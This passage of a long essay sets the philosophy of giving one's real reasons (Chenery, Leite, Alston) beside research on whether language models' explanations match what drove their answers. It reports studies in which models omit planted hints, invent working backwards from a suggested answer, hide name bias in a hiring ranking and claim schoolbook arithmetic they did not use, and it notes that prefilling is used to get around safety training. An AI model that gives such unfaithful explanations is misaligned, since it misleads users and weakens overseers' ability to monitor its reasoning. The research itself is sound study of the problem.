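A second problem is that people can give only the reasons that favour their claim. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis (2016) argue that people who favour a conclusion, and look for and weigh evidence in a biased way, will probably become more confident than the evidence warrants. Someone who hears only the reasons they found will probably become overconfident too. If Barry's results had been mixed, he could have mentioned only the good ones. Every reason he gave would have been true, but the friend would have been misled about how well his results as a whole supported the claim.

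A defender of the support view can reply that this is a failure of support, because the friend asked why the claim was worth believing and a one-sided selection doesn't answer that properly. The reply is fair, but a listener who doesn't have the rest of the evidence can't tell that anything is missing. The listener has some protection if they know that the speaker formed the belief by weighing all the evidence. In case A nobody needs this protection, because no further fact about 391 could outweigh a correct factorisation. In case B the recruiter sees both résumés but still needs it, because they may not read them closely and asked for a ranking so that someone else would weigh the merits.

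### The refutation argument

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also value what they call "engaged" or "open" dialogue, in which people offer their real reasons for a belief so that others can examine and criticise them, and they think rationalisation impedes it. This suggests a further argument for the own-grounds view, the refutation argument. People ask for reasons partly to test a claim, and they expect the speaker to give up the claim if the reasons fail. But a speaker who does not hold the claim for the stated reason has no cause to give it up when that reason is refuted. On this argument, a speaker does not meet the burden by giving a reason they do not rely on.

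Suppose the human recruiter ranks Bennett first because of her name but cites her eight years of experience. The manager finds that "eight" is a misprint for "three". The recruiter then says that staying with one company shows loyalty. The manager points out that Bennett's uncle owns the company, and the recruiter turns to Bennett's covering letter. The manager rebuts each reason, but the ranking stays the same because nobody has mentioned the real reason, her name.

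However, a speaker who keeps a claim after one reason for it is refuted may still have held it for that reason, because people often have several real grounds for the same belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the legs of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, where either the four or the one would keep it upright. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at nine because of the timetable, and also because the clerk said so, can lose either reason and keep the belief, even though both were grounds for it. Only a simple dispositional account would deny that both were grounds, since it ties each ground to a tendency to revise the belief when that ground is lost, and this looks like a weakness in the account. Keeping the claim becomes suspicious when the speaker has lost every reason they offered for it.

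The argument also leaves out everyone except the speaker. If the prosecutor finds a flaw in the superstitious lawyer's reasoning, the lawyer will still believe his client is innocent, because his belief rests on the cards. But the jurors will lose their reason to acquit. On a dialectical account, the lawyer will also lose his entitlement to the claim until he can support it some other way. Both results are useful, and neither depends on why the lawyer believes his client is innocent.

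Theorists of argument disagree about whether public results like these are enough. *Belief, Rationality and the "Jurisdiction of Argumentation"* (2010) discusses David Godden's criticism of theories based only on the commitments people take on in public. In a case like one of Godden's, a woman concedes because she thinks she isn't skilful enough to defend her view against a clever opponent, though she still believes she was right. Her concession ends the public dispute, but she will act on her old view once the rules of the discussion no longer bind her. Godden concludes that an argument effectively resolves a disagreement only if somebody's mind changes.

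The paper accepts that people who concede a point should, other things being equal, change their minds to match. But it prefers to treat this as a rule about belief or reasoning rather than a rule of argument, partly because observers can check only the public moves. A defender of the support view can draw the same distinction. The recruiter who keeps the ranking after losing every argument for it has done something wrong, but the wrong may be keeping the ranking rather than having offered Bennett's experience as support for it.

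That reply works well when listeners can decide for themselves. A pupil who finds a mistake in someone's multiplication can stop believing the result, even if the other person still believes it. The reply works less well when the speaker controls the decision, as the recruiter does if the manager merely signs off on the ranking. The manager then needs to address what the recruiter actually bases the ranking on, which is the name, and reasons the recruiter doesn't hold make that harder to find. The refutation argument is therefore strongest when the reasons are inconclusive, the speaker can easily find new ones and the listener depends on the speaker to change the decision.

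### Making a reason one's own by giving it

The philosopher Adam Leite rejects the assumption, common to both views, that a speaker's grounds are already settled when the challenge comes. Perrine's *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism* explains that, on Leite's account, justifying a belief can directly determine the reason for which a person holds it. A person can have a justified belief that does not yet rest on anything in particular, and can make a consideration the basis of that belief by citing it in the belief's defence.

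Leite's argument starts from the fact that we criticise people for their reasons, which makes sense only if the reasons are attributable to them. Oliveira, in *Epistemic Consent and Doxastic Justification*, quotes Leite as holding that a state is not attributable in the relevant sense if conscious deliberation never directly determines it. On this view, a consideration is someone's reason only if the person endorses it as adequate and "is committed to responding in appropriate ways" if it turns out not to be. The endorsement can be tacit, so people need not have rehearsed their reasons in advance. Oliveira notes that other philosophers require less. Some hold that people can own a belief simply by identifying with the mental process that produced it, even if they could never have inspected that process.

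Leite's position, applied to Barry, falls between the support view and the own-grounds view. Hope led Barry to his belief, but if he sincerely cites his results when the friend asks, he can make them his reason from then on. He would then have to reconsider his belief if the university announced that it had mixed up his papers with someone else's. The refutation argument would therefore not apply to him, because refuting his reason could undermine his claim.

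Whether the claim really would fall with the reason depends on what "committed" means. It could mean that Barry now ought to reconsider if the results prove wrong, or that he actually would. Giving a reason can create the obligation immediately, but it can't guarantee a change in what sustains the belief. The superstitious lawyer endorses his line of reasoning as sincerely as anyone could, and it still has no effect on him. People also often misjudge what moved them, so Barry's sincerity doesn't establish that he would reconsider. Leite's account explains how a speaker can become answerable for a reason given late, but finding out whether the claim would fall with that reason takes something like a test.

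William Alston's work suggests a different objection. *Why Justification Matters* quotes his view that we came to have the concept of a justified belief because people challenge each other's beliefs and respond to such challenges. But Alston distinguishes being justified, a property of a belief, from justifying, something people do. He thinks a justified belief must be able to survive a challenge, but he calls it "absurd" to require that it has already survived one. The believer doesn't have to be able to answer the challenge either, so a small child can have justified beliefs. Leite, by contrast, accepts that young children and animals have no justified beliefs of the kind at issue, because they can't justify them.

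If Alston is right, what Barry says to the friend cannot make his belief justified at the time he first expressed it, because it rested on hope. But the duty to answer a challenge arises when someone makes one, and it concerns what the speaker can offer then. So Alston can be right about the belief and Barry can still have met this duty, provided he now holds the claim for the reason he gives.

Perrine's own criticisms concern other parts of Leite's theory. One is about Leite's rule that a speaker may refuse to give further reasons when they correctly and responsibly take there to be no reason to doubt the claim. Perrine imagines someone who has carefully studied a state's tax law and correctly concludes that houses built between 1962 and 1975 don't qualify for a certain tax break. By Leite's rule, a friend who needs help with a tax return should not ask for the reasons, but obviously the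 friend may ask. A speaker still has a duty to give their grounds, however good those grounds are, and the two views agree on this.

The other criticism is that Leite's view leads to a regress. Leite holds that people are justified in a belief only if they can give a good reason for it, and that they must be justified in believing that reason too. Perrine imagines Selina, who has three justified beliefs on some topic, each a good reason for the others. She bases the first on the second and the second on the third, but can then defend the third only by arguing in a circle. Leite would let her say that there is no reason to doubt the third belief, then that there is no reason to doubt that, and so on. Perrine doubts that finite people could continue this indefinitely. Perrine also doubts that saying there are no reasons against a claim gives a reason for it, just as someone who asked for a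 reason would not be satisfied with "there are lots of reasons for it".

The regress is a serious problem for Leite's theory of justification as a whole, but it does not show that giving a reason can never make it one's own. Perrine grants that Selina can decide what her beliefs are based on, and uses this ability to start the regress.

### What American courts require of agencies

American law applies something like the own-grounds view to government agencies and something like the support view to lower courts. The rule for agencies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought about 8% of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The final plan converted preferred shares into common stock in a new company, but the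 Commission excluded the managers' shares and made them surrender these for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It found no fraud, and conceded that the purchases showed "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price". But it said that courts had already established principles that prohibited managers from trading in such circumstances.

The Supreme Court found that those principles did not do this. The Commission then argued instead that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing of the process. The Court accepted that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to protect the public, and that the Commission could have developed new standards. But the Commission had not relied on any such standard when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that basis.

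In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court says that an appeal court must affirm a lower court's correct result even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". The Court explains that agency cases differ because of who has the power to supply the missing ground. An appeal court can supply a point of law itself, and sending the case back just to get the same result would be wasteful. But if the result depends on a fact that only a jury may determine, the appeal court can't take the jury's place. An agency's policy judgment is like the jury's finding because Congress gave that judgment to the agency, and a court that supplied it would be making the agency's decision. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* describes the rule as applying where the law does not compel the agency's action and the agency must use judgment and discretion.

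This explanation doesn't easily fit Congress. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds Congress never stated, although making those laws involves plenty of judgment that no court may exercise. Courts probably treat agencies differently because agencies use delegated power. Congress gives an agency authority for certain purposes, so it matters whether the agency was pursuing them. No one gives Congress its power on such terms.

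This explanation applies fairly well to cases A and B. Whether 391 is prime is like a point of law. Anyone competent can supply the right ground, and it would be pointless to reject a correct answer because it began as a guess. The ranking in case B calls for judgment, since nothing about the two résumés compels either order. When the recruiter has handed that judgment over, the ranking is worth having only if someone or something weighed the candidates' merits. Finding a merit that would have justified the ranking doesn't show that this happened. But a manager who reads the résumés and makes a new ranking no longer depends on the original grounds.

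Agencies can also make a new decision. After the first ruling, the Commission reconsidered the managers' shares and reached the same result for a new reason, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The Court applied the limits of this option in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended DACA, saying it was unlawful. The programme protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. After a district court found the department's explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a memorandum that kept the decision and added policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons. The department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it could not add new reasons to the old decision.

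The law therefore allows something similar to what Leite describes, but on a stricter condition. An agency can adopt new reasons as its grounds only if it reopens the question and decides it again. By that standard, Barry would have to reconsider in light of his results, not just mention them, whether he was going to get an A, and be prepared to conclude that he wouldn't get one.

Accountability may be part of the explanation too. In *Regents*, the Court said that making agencies issue a new decision lets the public respond to the reasons, and gives people confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit. But Eidelson observes that courts reviewing agency decisions for arbitrariness have not traditionally treated political accountability as their concern. Accountability alone also could not explain why courts are so lenient towards Congress, whose members must stand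 for election.

Some lawyers think the rule goes too far. *Chenery Unmasked* calls it "wrong — or at least not quite right", because it is categorical even though relying on later rationales is sometimes sensible. The Court's own point about waste suggests one such situation, in which the agency would plainly make the same decision again for the new reason. The rule is rather weak in another respect, since it holds agencies to the grounds in the record, which need not be what moved the officials. An agency could satisfy it by writing down a respectable reason at the time, even if something else had decided the matter. The model in case B could have done the same by citing Bennett's eight years in the same message as the ranking.

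## How a language model produces a reason when asked

A model can give its own grounds for a claim only if some information about how it reached the claim is still available when it writes the explanation. How much is available depends on whether the user asks "Why?" in the turn after the answer, whether the model wrote a reasoning trace before answering, and whether someone else wrote the answer and inserted it into the model's turn.

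### What later text can draw on

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for that token's position. These numbers, the model's internal states, contain far more information than the token itself. Just before an answer begins, for example, they include whatever makes the model more likely to produce "not" than "prime".

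A mechanism called attention lets the layers at a later position use information from the states at earlier positions. Information doesn't flow the other way, so a question the user types now can't alter the states that came before the answer. The software usually keeps what attention needs in a cache. If it has discarded the cache, the same model can recompute the same states from the same text, apart from rounding differences.

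Attention lets a layer read only what earlier positions had computed by the same depth in the stack. If the model works something out in its last few layers, only the last few layers at later positions can read it, which leaves little further computation that can use it. The output of the final layer reaches later positions only through the token that the software picked. Every token enters at the bottom of the stack, so all the layers can use written text, which is one reason writing out its working helps a model.

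### "Why?" in the next turn

In cases A and B, the visible text consists of the user's first message, the answer and the new question. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". A conversation continues only because each new request includes the earlier messages, both the user's and the model's.

The fresh text argument is based on this arrangement. A chatbot carries only text from one turn to the next, and that text contains the answer but not the process that produced it. So when a user asks why, the model has no memory of deciding. It writes what a person who had given that answer would plausibly say, as its training prepared it to do. Any match between the explanation and what really produced the answer is a coincidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a model generates its explanations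 by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about that process, so its explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

The argument is right about what the software sends but leaves out what the model computes. When the model processes the conversation, it has the states that preceded its answer, either cached or recomputed. If the model in case A had already found the factor 17 before it wrote "not", a later position could in principle read the 17 from those states, and the match between explanation and cause would then not be a coincidence.

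But the explanation may not use those states. Neither stage of a model's training normally checks an explanation against the computation behind the answer, though researchers have trained some models specifically to report on themselves. In case A the model doesn't need its earlier states, since it can factor 391 when the user asks. The answer may also have depended on chance. If the model gave "not" a probability of 60% and the software happened to pick it, no state contains a reason why the software picked that word over the alternatives.

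Case B is harder for the model to explain. The name decided the ranking, since swapping the names would have reversed it. But the model had not processed the swapped résumés when it first replied, so it had no record of that result. Its states contained the names, the years of service and some leaning towards Bennett. To report that the name made the difference, the model would also have to represent how the name affected that leaning, or work this out afterwards. It might do this by ranking the résumés again as if the names were swapped, but that would be a new judgement, and the model might be less biased when checking for bias.

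### A reasoning trace before the answer

In case A, the model might divide 391 by 3, 7, 11 and 13 in its reasoning trace, find a remainder each time, and then find that 17 goes in exactly 23 times. It can base its answer on that line and copy the line when asked to explain. It can then give a real ground for its answer without any special insight into its own states.

However, the answer can still draw directly on the user's message. In case B, a trace could compare the candidates' experience at length and never mention their names, while the names still influenced the ranking through attention. A trace therefore offers a likely ground for the answer but doesn't show that the answer rests on it. Order also matters within a single message, because a sentence about Bennett's eight years can influence the ranking only if it comes before the ranking.

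Users often see a summary instead of the trace. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, the company does not show developers the raw trace but lets them request a summary. If a separate model writes the summary, it has only the text of the trace. Such a summary can describe the trace accurately and still mislead the user about the answer if the trace left out something important. A model that summarizes its own reasoning at the end of its reply can also draw on the states it computed while writing the trace.

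If the user asks "Why?" in the next turn, the model may no longer have the trace. The companies' current documentation gives these defaults for software that developers build on their models:

- OpenAI leaves traces from earlier turns out of the context for models released before GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 models can use them, provided that the request includes or links to the earlier output.
- According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, traces stay in context for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's system removes them for older models, though developers can override the default either way.
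- According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, models from Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards use the reasoning from all previous turns if the developer sends back the encrypted records that came with it.

A trace can also be lost without the user noticing. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that on several recent Claude models, a trace remains usable only if everything before it in the conversation is unchanged. If a developer has edited an earlier message, the request either fails or goes ahead without the trace. Some models also can't read each other's traces. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, the system drops the earlier traces for that request and reports no error to the developer's software. Opus would then be explaining an answer that Fable gave, and it could consult only its own states from reading Fable's words.

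When the trace is dropped, the model has to recompute its states at the answer without it, as if it had read the question followed directly by the answer. If a trace in case A found the factors and was then dropped, the model must find them again when the user asks why, unless the answer mentioned them. The fresh text argument is much stronger here, because neither the working nor the states that depended on it survive.

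Many models also write a new reasoning trace before they answer the "Why?". They can use it to check the multiplication or reread the résumés, which should improve the support they offer. This doesn't make the explanation a better account of how they reached the first answer, since the new trace may contain reasons that played no part in it.

### An answer that someone else inserted

Because developers send the earlier messages themselves, they can include one that the model never wrote and label it as the model's. Some systems also let them write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Suppose a developer inserts "No, 391 is not prime" and then asks why. The model could reply that 17 × 23 = 391, which supports the claim as well as it did in case A. But this reply can't be a true account of why the model made the claim, because the model didn't make it.

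In this set-up, no reasoning by the model led to the inserted words, so it has no trace to consult. But its states from just before the insertion still reflect the answer it was about to produce. If that answer differed from the inserted words, the model could detect the mismatch.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when they have given a reply they didn't intend. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

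Lindsey then recorded the model's states as it prepared to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents the concept of bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's states at the original sentence, before the inserted word, and asked the same question. The model now denied meaning to say "bread" less often, and sometimes claimed it had meant to.

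The full experiment paired 50 sentences with inserted words and compared three conditions: no planted concept, the concept that matched the inserted word, and the concept of some other word. Lindsey included the unrelated concept to check that tampering alone did not cause the effect. Models disowned the inserted word less often when Lindsey planted the matching concept slightly past the middle of the stack. Planting it after the inserted word, in the question about whether the model had meant it, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

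This is good evidence against the strong form of the fresh text argument. The sentence, the inserted word and the question were the same whether or not Lindsey planted a concept, so the text alone can't explain why the model's answer changed. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the inserted word with its earlier prediction of what it would say, which Lindsey calls its prior "intentions". Such a check could be useful because people use prefilling to get around a model's safety training.

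In the two examples that Lindsey describes in detail, however, Opus 4.1 accepted the inserted word as its own and made up an explanation of why it had come to mind, when in fact a researcher had planted the concept. It stated one of these explanations confidently and backed away from the other after recognising that it was bizarre. So a model's answer to "Did you mean to say that?" can depend on its earlier states while its answer to "Why?" is made up. The check also can't distinguish the model's own intentions from ones a researcher planted.

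### How often models report their earlier states

Lindsey also told models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their network and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own mention of the word. Anthropic's released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

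The success rate depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 seemed to notice the concept in 2 of 50 replies. Lindsey stresses that failure is the norm, and that even successful replies may contain invented detail. In one, the model described the injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

In that experiment, Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the model replied, but a user who asks "Why?" is asking about states from an earlier turn. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept earlier, so the model could detect it only through what remained in the cache.

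When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. These figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8% when the researchers added a document that explained how a model might read its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. When they examined the model's layers individually, they found strong signs of detection that faded in the last two or three layers. The model had the information from the earlier turn and had partly processed it, but it answered "no" by default.

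Some of this effect may not be introspection. Injecting a concept also shifted the model's answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On the other hand, the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Random interference wouldn't produce that pattern. The explanatory document also doesn't help every model. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

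Other researchers have reproduced the finding that models can notice an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across a range of prompts. It traces the ability to the training that follows next-token prediction, and finds that models are capable of more than they show by default. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify what. The models tend to name common, concrete things that nobody had injected.

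The task is probably easier in these experiments than in case B. An injected concept is out of place, and Lindsey suggests that models may detect it as an anomaly. If a model favours Bennett's name because of patterns in its training data, that processing is normal for the model, so an anomaly detector might not pick it up. Lindsey also acknowledges that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions.

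### Whether an explanation has to trace the mechanism

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a list of the internal steps that produced it. A person answering the question doesn't report the activity of neurons either. Choi therefore argues that critics who say language models "cannot explain themselves" expect the wrong kind of explanation, and concludes that people and models both explain themselves at the level of content, without clear access to their own mechanisms.

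Choi is right that nobody in cases A and B wants a printout of the model's states, but an explanation in terms of content can still be false about what led to the answer. Choi counts a model's justification as correct if it is consistent with the structure of its subject matter. By that standard, 17 × 23 = 391 is an excellent explanation, and Bennett's eight years of experience may be an acceptable one. The standard tests whether a reason supports the answer. Hughes, however, wants to know what led to the answer, and "her name" would also be an explanation in terms of content.

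## Evidence that stated reasons can differ from what drove the answer

A model's explanation can differ from what produced its answer in three ways, and a single explanation can combine all three. The model can give a false reason, such as a calculation it never did or a fact that isn't true. It can omit something that influenced the answer, as the model in case B does when it leaves out the names. It can also cite a reason that made no difference to its answer, even if that reason is true and relevant.

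The three kinds of mismatch have different effects on a model's account of how it reached its answer and on its support for that answer. Omitting an influence makes the account misleading but can leave the support just as strong. A reason that played no causal role doesn't belong in the account, but it can still be good support. A false reason makes the account inaccurate if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and undermines the support if it gets the facts wrong.

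Most experiments examine the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, rather than a reply to "Why?" in the next turn. They are still relevant to such replies, because a model that leaves an influence out of its trace has no written record of it to draw on later. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, the sense used so far, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the explanation. Only explanatory faithfulness applies to a reply that comes after the answer.

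### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews two 2023 papers that set the pattern for later work. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority. The models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations omitted this influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that the models wrote detailed arguments for the answer the bias favoured even when it was wrong. In those cases, the arguments also failed to support the answer.

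Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut short Claude models' written reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the models changed their answers. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a great deal between tasks. On tasks where they depended on it little, the written reasons are a poor explanation of how the model reached its answer, though they may still be good reasons to believe the answer.

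Later researchers used Turpin's method and also counted how often models acknowledge the influence. Suppose they give a model 1,000 questions with four options each, asking each question once as it stands and once with an added line saying that a professor favours some option the model did not choose without the line. With this hint, the model switches to the professor's option on 240 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 60. In 84 of those 240 cases, the model writes that it is relying on the professor, so the raw rate of acknowledgement is 84 ÷ 240, or 35%.

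Some of those 240 switches would have happened without the hint, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The 60 switches to other options were split between two options, an average of 30 each, so chance probably accounts for about 30 of the switches to the professor's option too. That leaves about 210 that the hint caused. If all 84 acknowledgements belong to these, the corrected rate is 84 ÷ 210, or 40%. In general, if a share *p* of answers switch to the hinted option, a share *q* switch to other options and each question has *n* options, the corrected rate is the raw rate divided by 1 − *q*/((*n* − 2)*p*).

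Even the corrected rate leaves out the questions on which the hint changed nothing. Suppose the model also cites the professor on 266 of the other 760 questions, which is also 35%. A reader then couldn't use a mention of the professor to judge whether the hint had mattered. Cheah and colleagues therefore count all four combinations of influence and mention, and treat an explanation as faithful only if it mentions a factor that influenced the answer or omits one that didn't.

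Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, leaked grading code and a note about unauthorised access to the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

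Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, a figure not corrected for chance. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest. Models acknowledged a hint that came from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

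In all these cases, the models didn't acknowledge the hint, so their explanations left out something that influenced their answers. Young's hinted answers were also wrong, and no sound argument leads to a wrong answer, so whatever reasons the models gave for them were bad support as well.

Young searched the traces and final answers for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, users who read only the answer usually don't learn about the hint.

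The exact percentages are not very reliable. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double that of Chen and colleagues, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The results also depend on which language model researchers use to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, one of Young's methods found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the other in 97.3%. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

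### Hints and newer models

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that recent models still use such hints. Anthropic has stated in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that its recent models hardly use them, which would make the test useless. The replication covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and all of them followed some hints to wrong answers. In one test, ten worked examples had a black square beside the chosen option. When the square appeared beside a wrong option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it on 24% of the questions. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most and rarely acknowledged them. For the newest models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so the full trace may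 mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap came from a flaw in the correction for chance, which assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. A correct hint counts only if the model first got the question wrong, and a model that changes its answer to such a question will often reach the right one without the hint's help. For example, if 40 answers switch to a correct hint, 15 of them by chance, and 10 acknowledge the hint, the true rate is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. A correction that removes only 5 chance switches gives 10 ÷ 35, or 29%. Dropping every question that the model ever got right in repeated attempts without a hint reduced the median gap to 19 points, but the gap persisted in every model.

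When a hint is correct, the model can find good reasons for the answer, but it is also least likely to say where the answer came from. This is a problem for judging an account by how well its reasons support the answer. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

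Developers publish little that would show whether the reasons given by the models they released in the second half of 2026 match what drove the answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which draws on the safety reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they measure faithfulness and present the results differently. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate papers but does not report such tests systematically in its safety reports.

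### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Few real questions come with a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches in plainly worded questions without one. They generated 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The right answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other. They asked 15 leading models each question ten times.

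In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one reply it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. But it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in one reply it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

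The researchers flagged a pair of questions only if the model scored at least 50 percentage points higher on one than on the other. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across all questions of the same type, and that lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they flagged only two pairs when it could write a short reasoning trace. With a much longer trace, its rate rose slightly because it made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

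In many of these pairs, the model changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two replies. At least one of those dates is false, so it can't support the answer, and a user could catch the error by looking up the film. In the river example, the model instead changed its standard of comparison. If a tendency to answer "no" produced the second answer, the remark about continents played no part in producing it, and the explanation left out the tendency that did. A user who asked only one of the two questions would have no way to notice this.

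The researchers have not established that the model leans towards an answer before it reasons. A different word order might lead the model to recall different facts, which might then produce the answer. In that case the reasons would be wrong but would still be the model's grounds. However, the researchers could partly read the lean from the model's internal states before the reasoning began. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to tests that compare a model's behaviour on altered inputs, because even a missing comma can change its output. But chance variation is unlikely to explain most of the pairs. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

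The same paper reports that on hard mathematics questions, models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as if they had proved it. When the researchers showed a model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical. In these cases the answer is correct, but the proof gives a false reason for it and so does not support it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

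Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They mapped which recognisable features of its internal states contributed to one another and to the answer, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum as something near 92. The other used only the last digits, relying on what amounts to a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

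When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method that schools teach. It said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This explanation fully supports the answer, but it is false as an account of how the model reached it. The example resembles case A, except that here somebody has looked inside the model and found that it did not follow the procedure it described.

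The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in text but learned to add by a separate process that gave it different methods. Their map is incomplete, so it could have missed part of the computation, but they also tested the last-digit feature directly. While completing a journal citation, the model used the same feature to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the feature to add.

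In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and then multiply it by 5, but it could not work out the cosine. The researchers told it that a person had solved the problem by hand and got 4. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts that the model worked backwards from this hint and reported a cosine of 0.8, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model adjusted its working to reach that one. It gave a false reason for its answer and left out the hint's influence. The reason also could not support the answer, because the model had derived the 0.8 from that answer. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the map showed that the model did take the square root of 64, as its working implied.

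### Influences that nobody planted

Researchers who plant a hint know what to look for, but a company that uses a model to screen applications usually doesn't know what might be swaying it. Arcuschin and colleagues, in the 2026 work that found the effect of religion on loan decisions, automated the search:

1. A language model reads a small sample of applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might matter.
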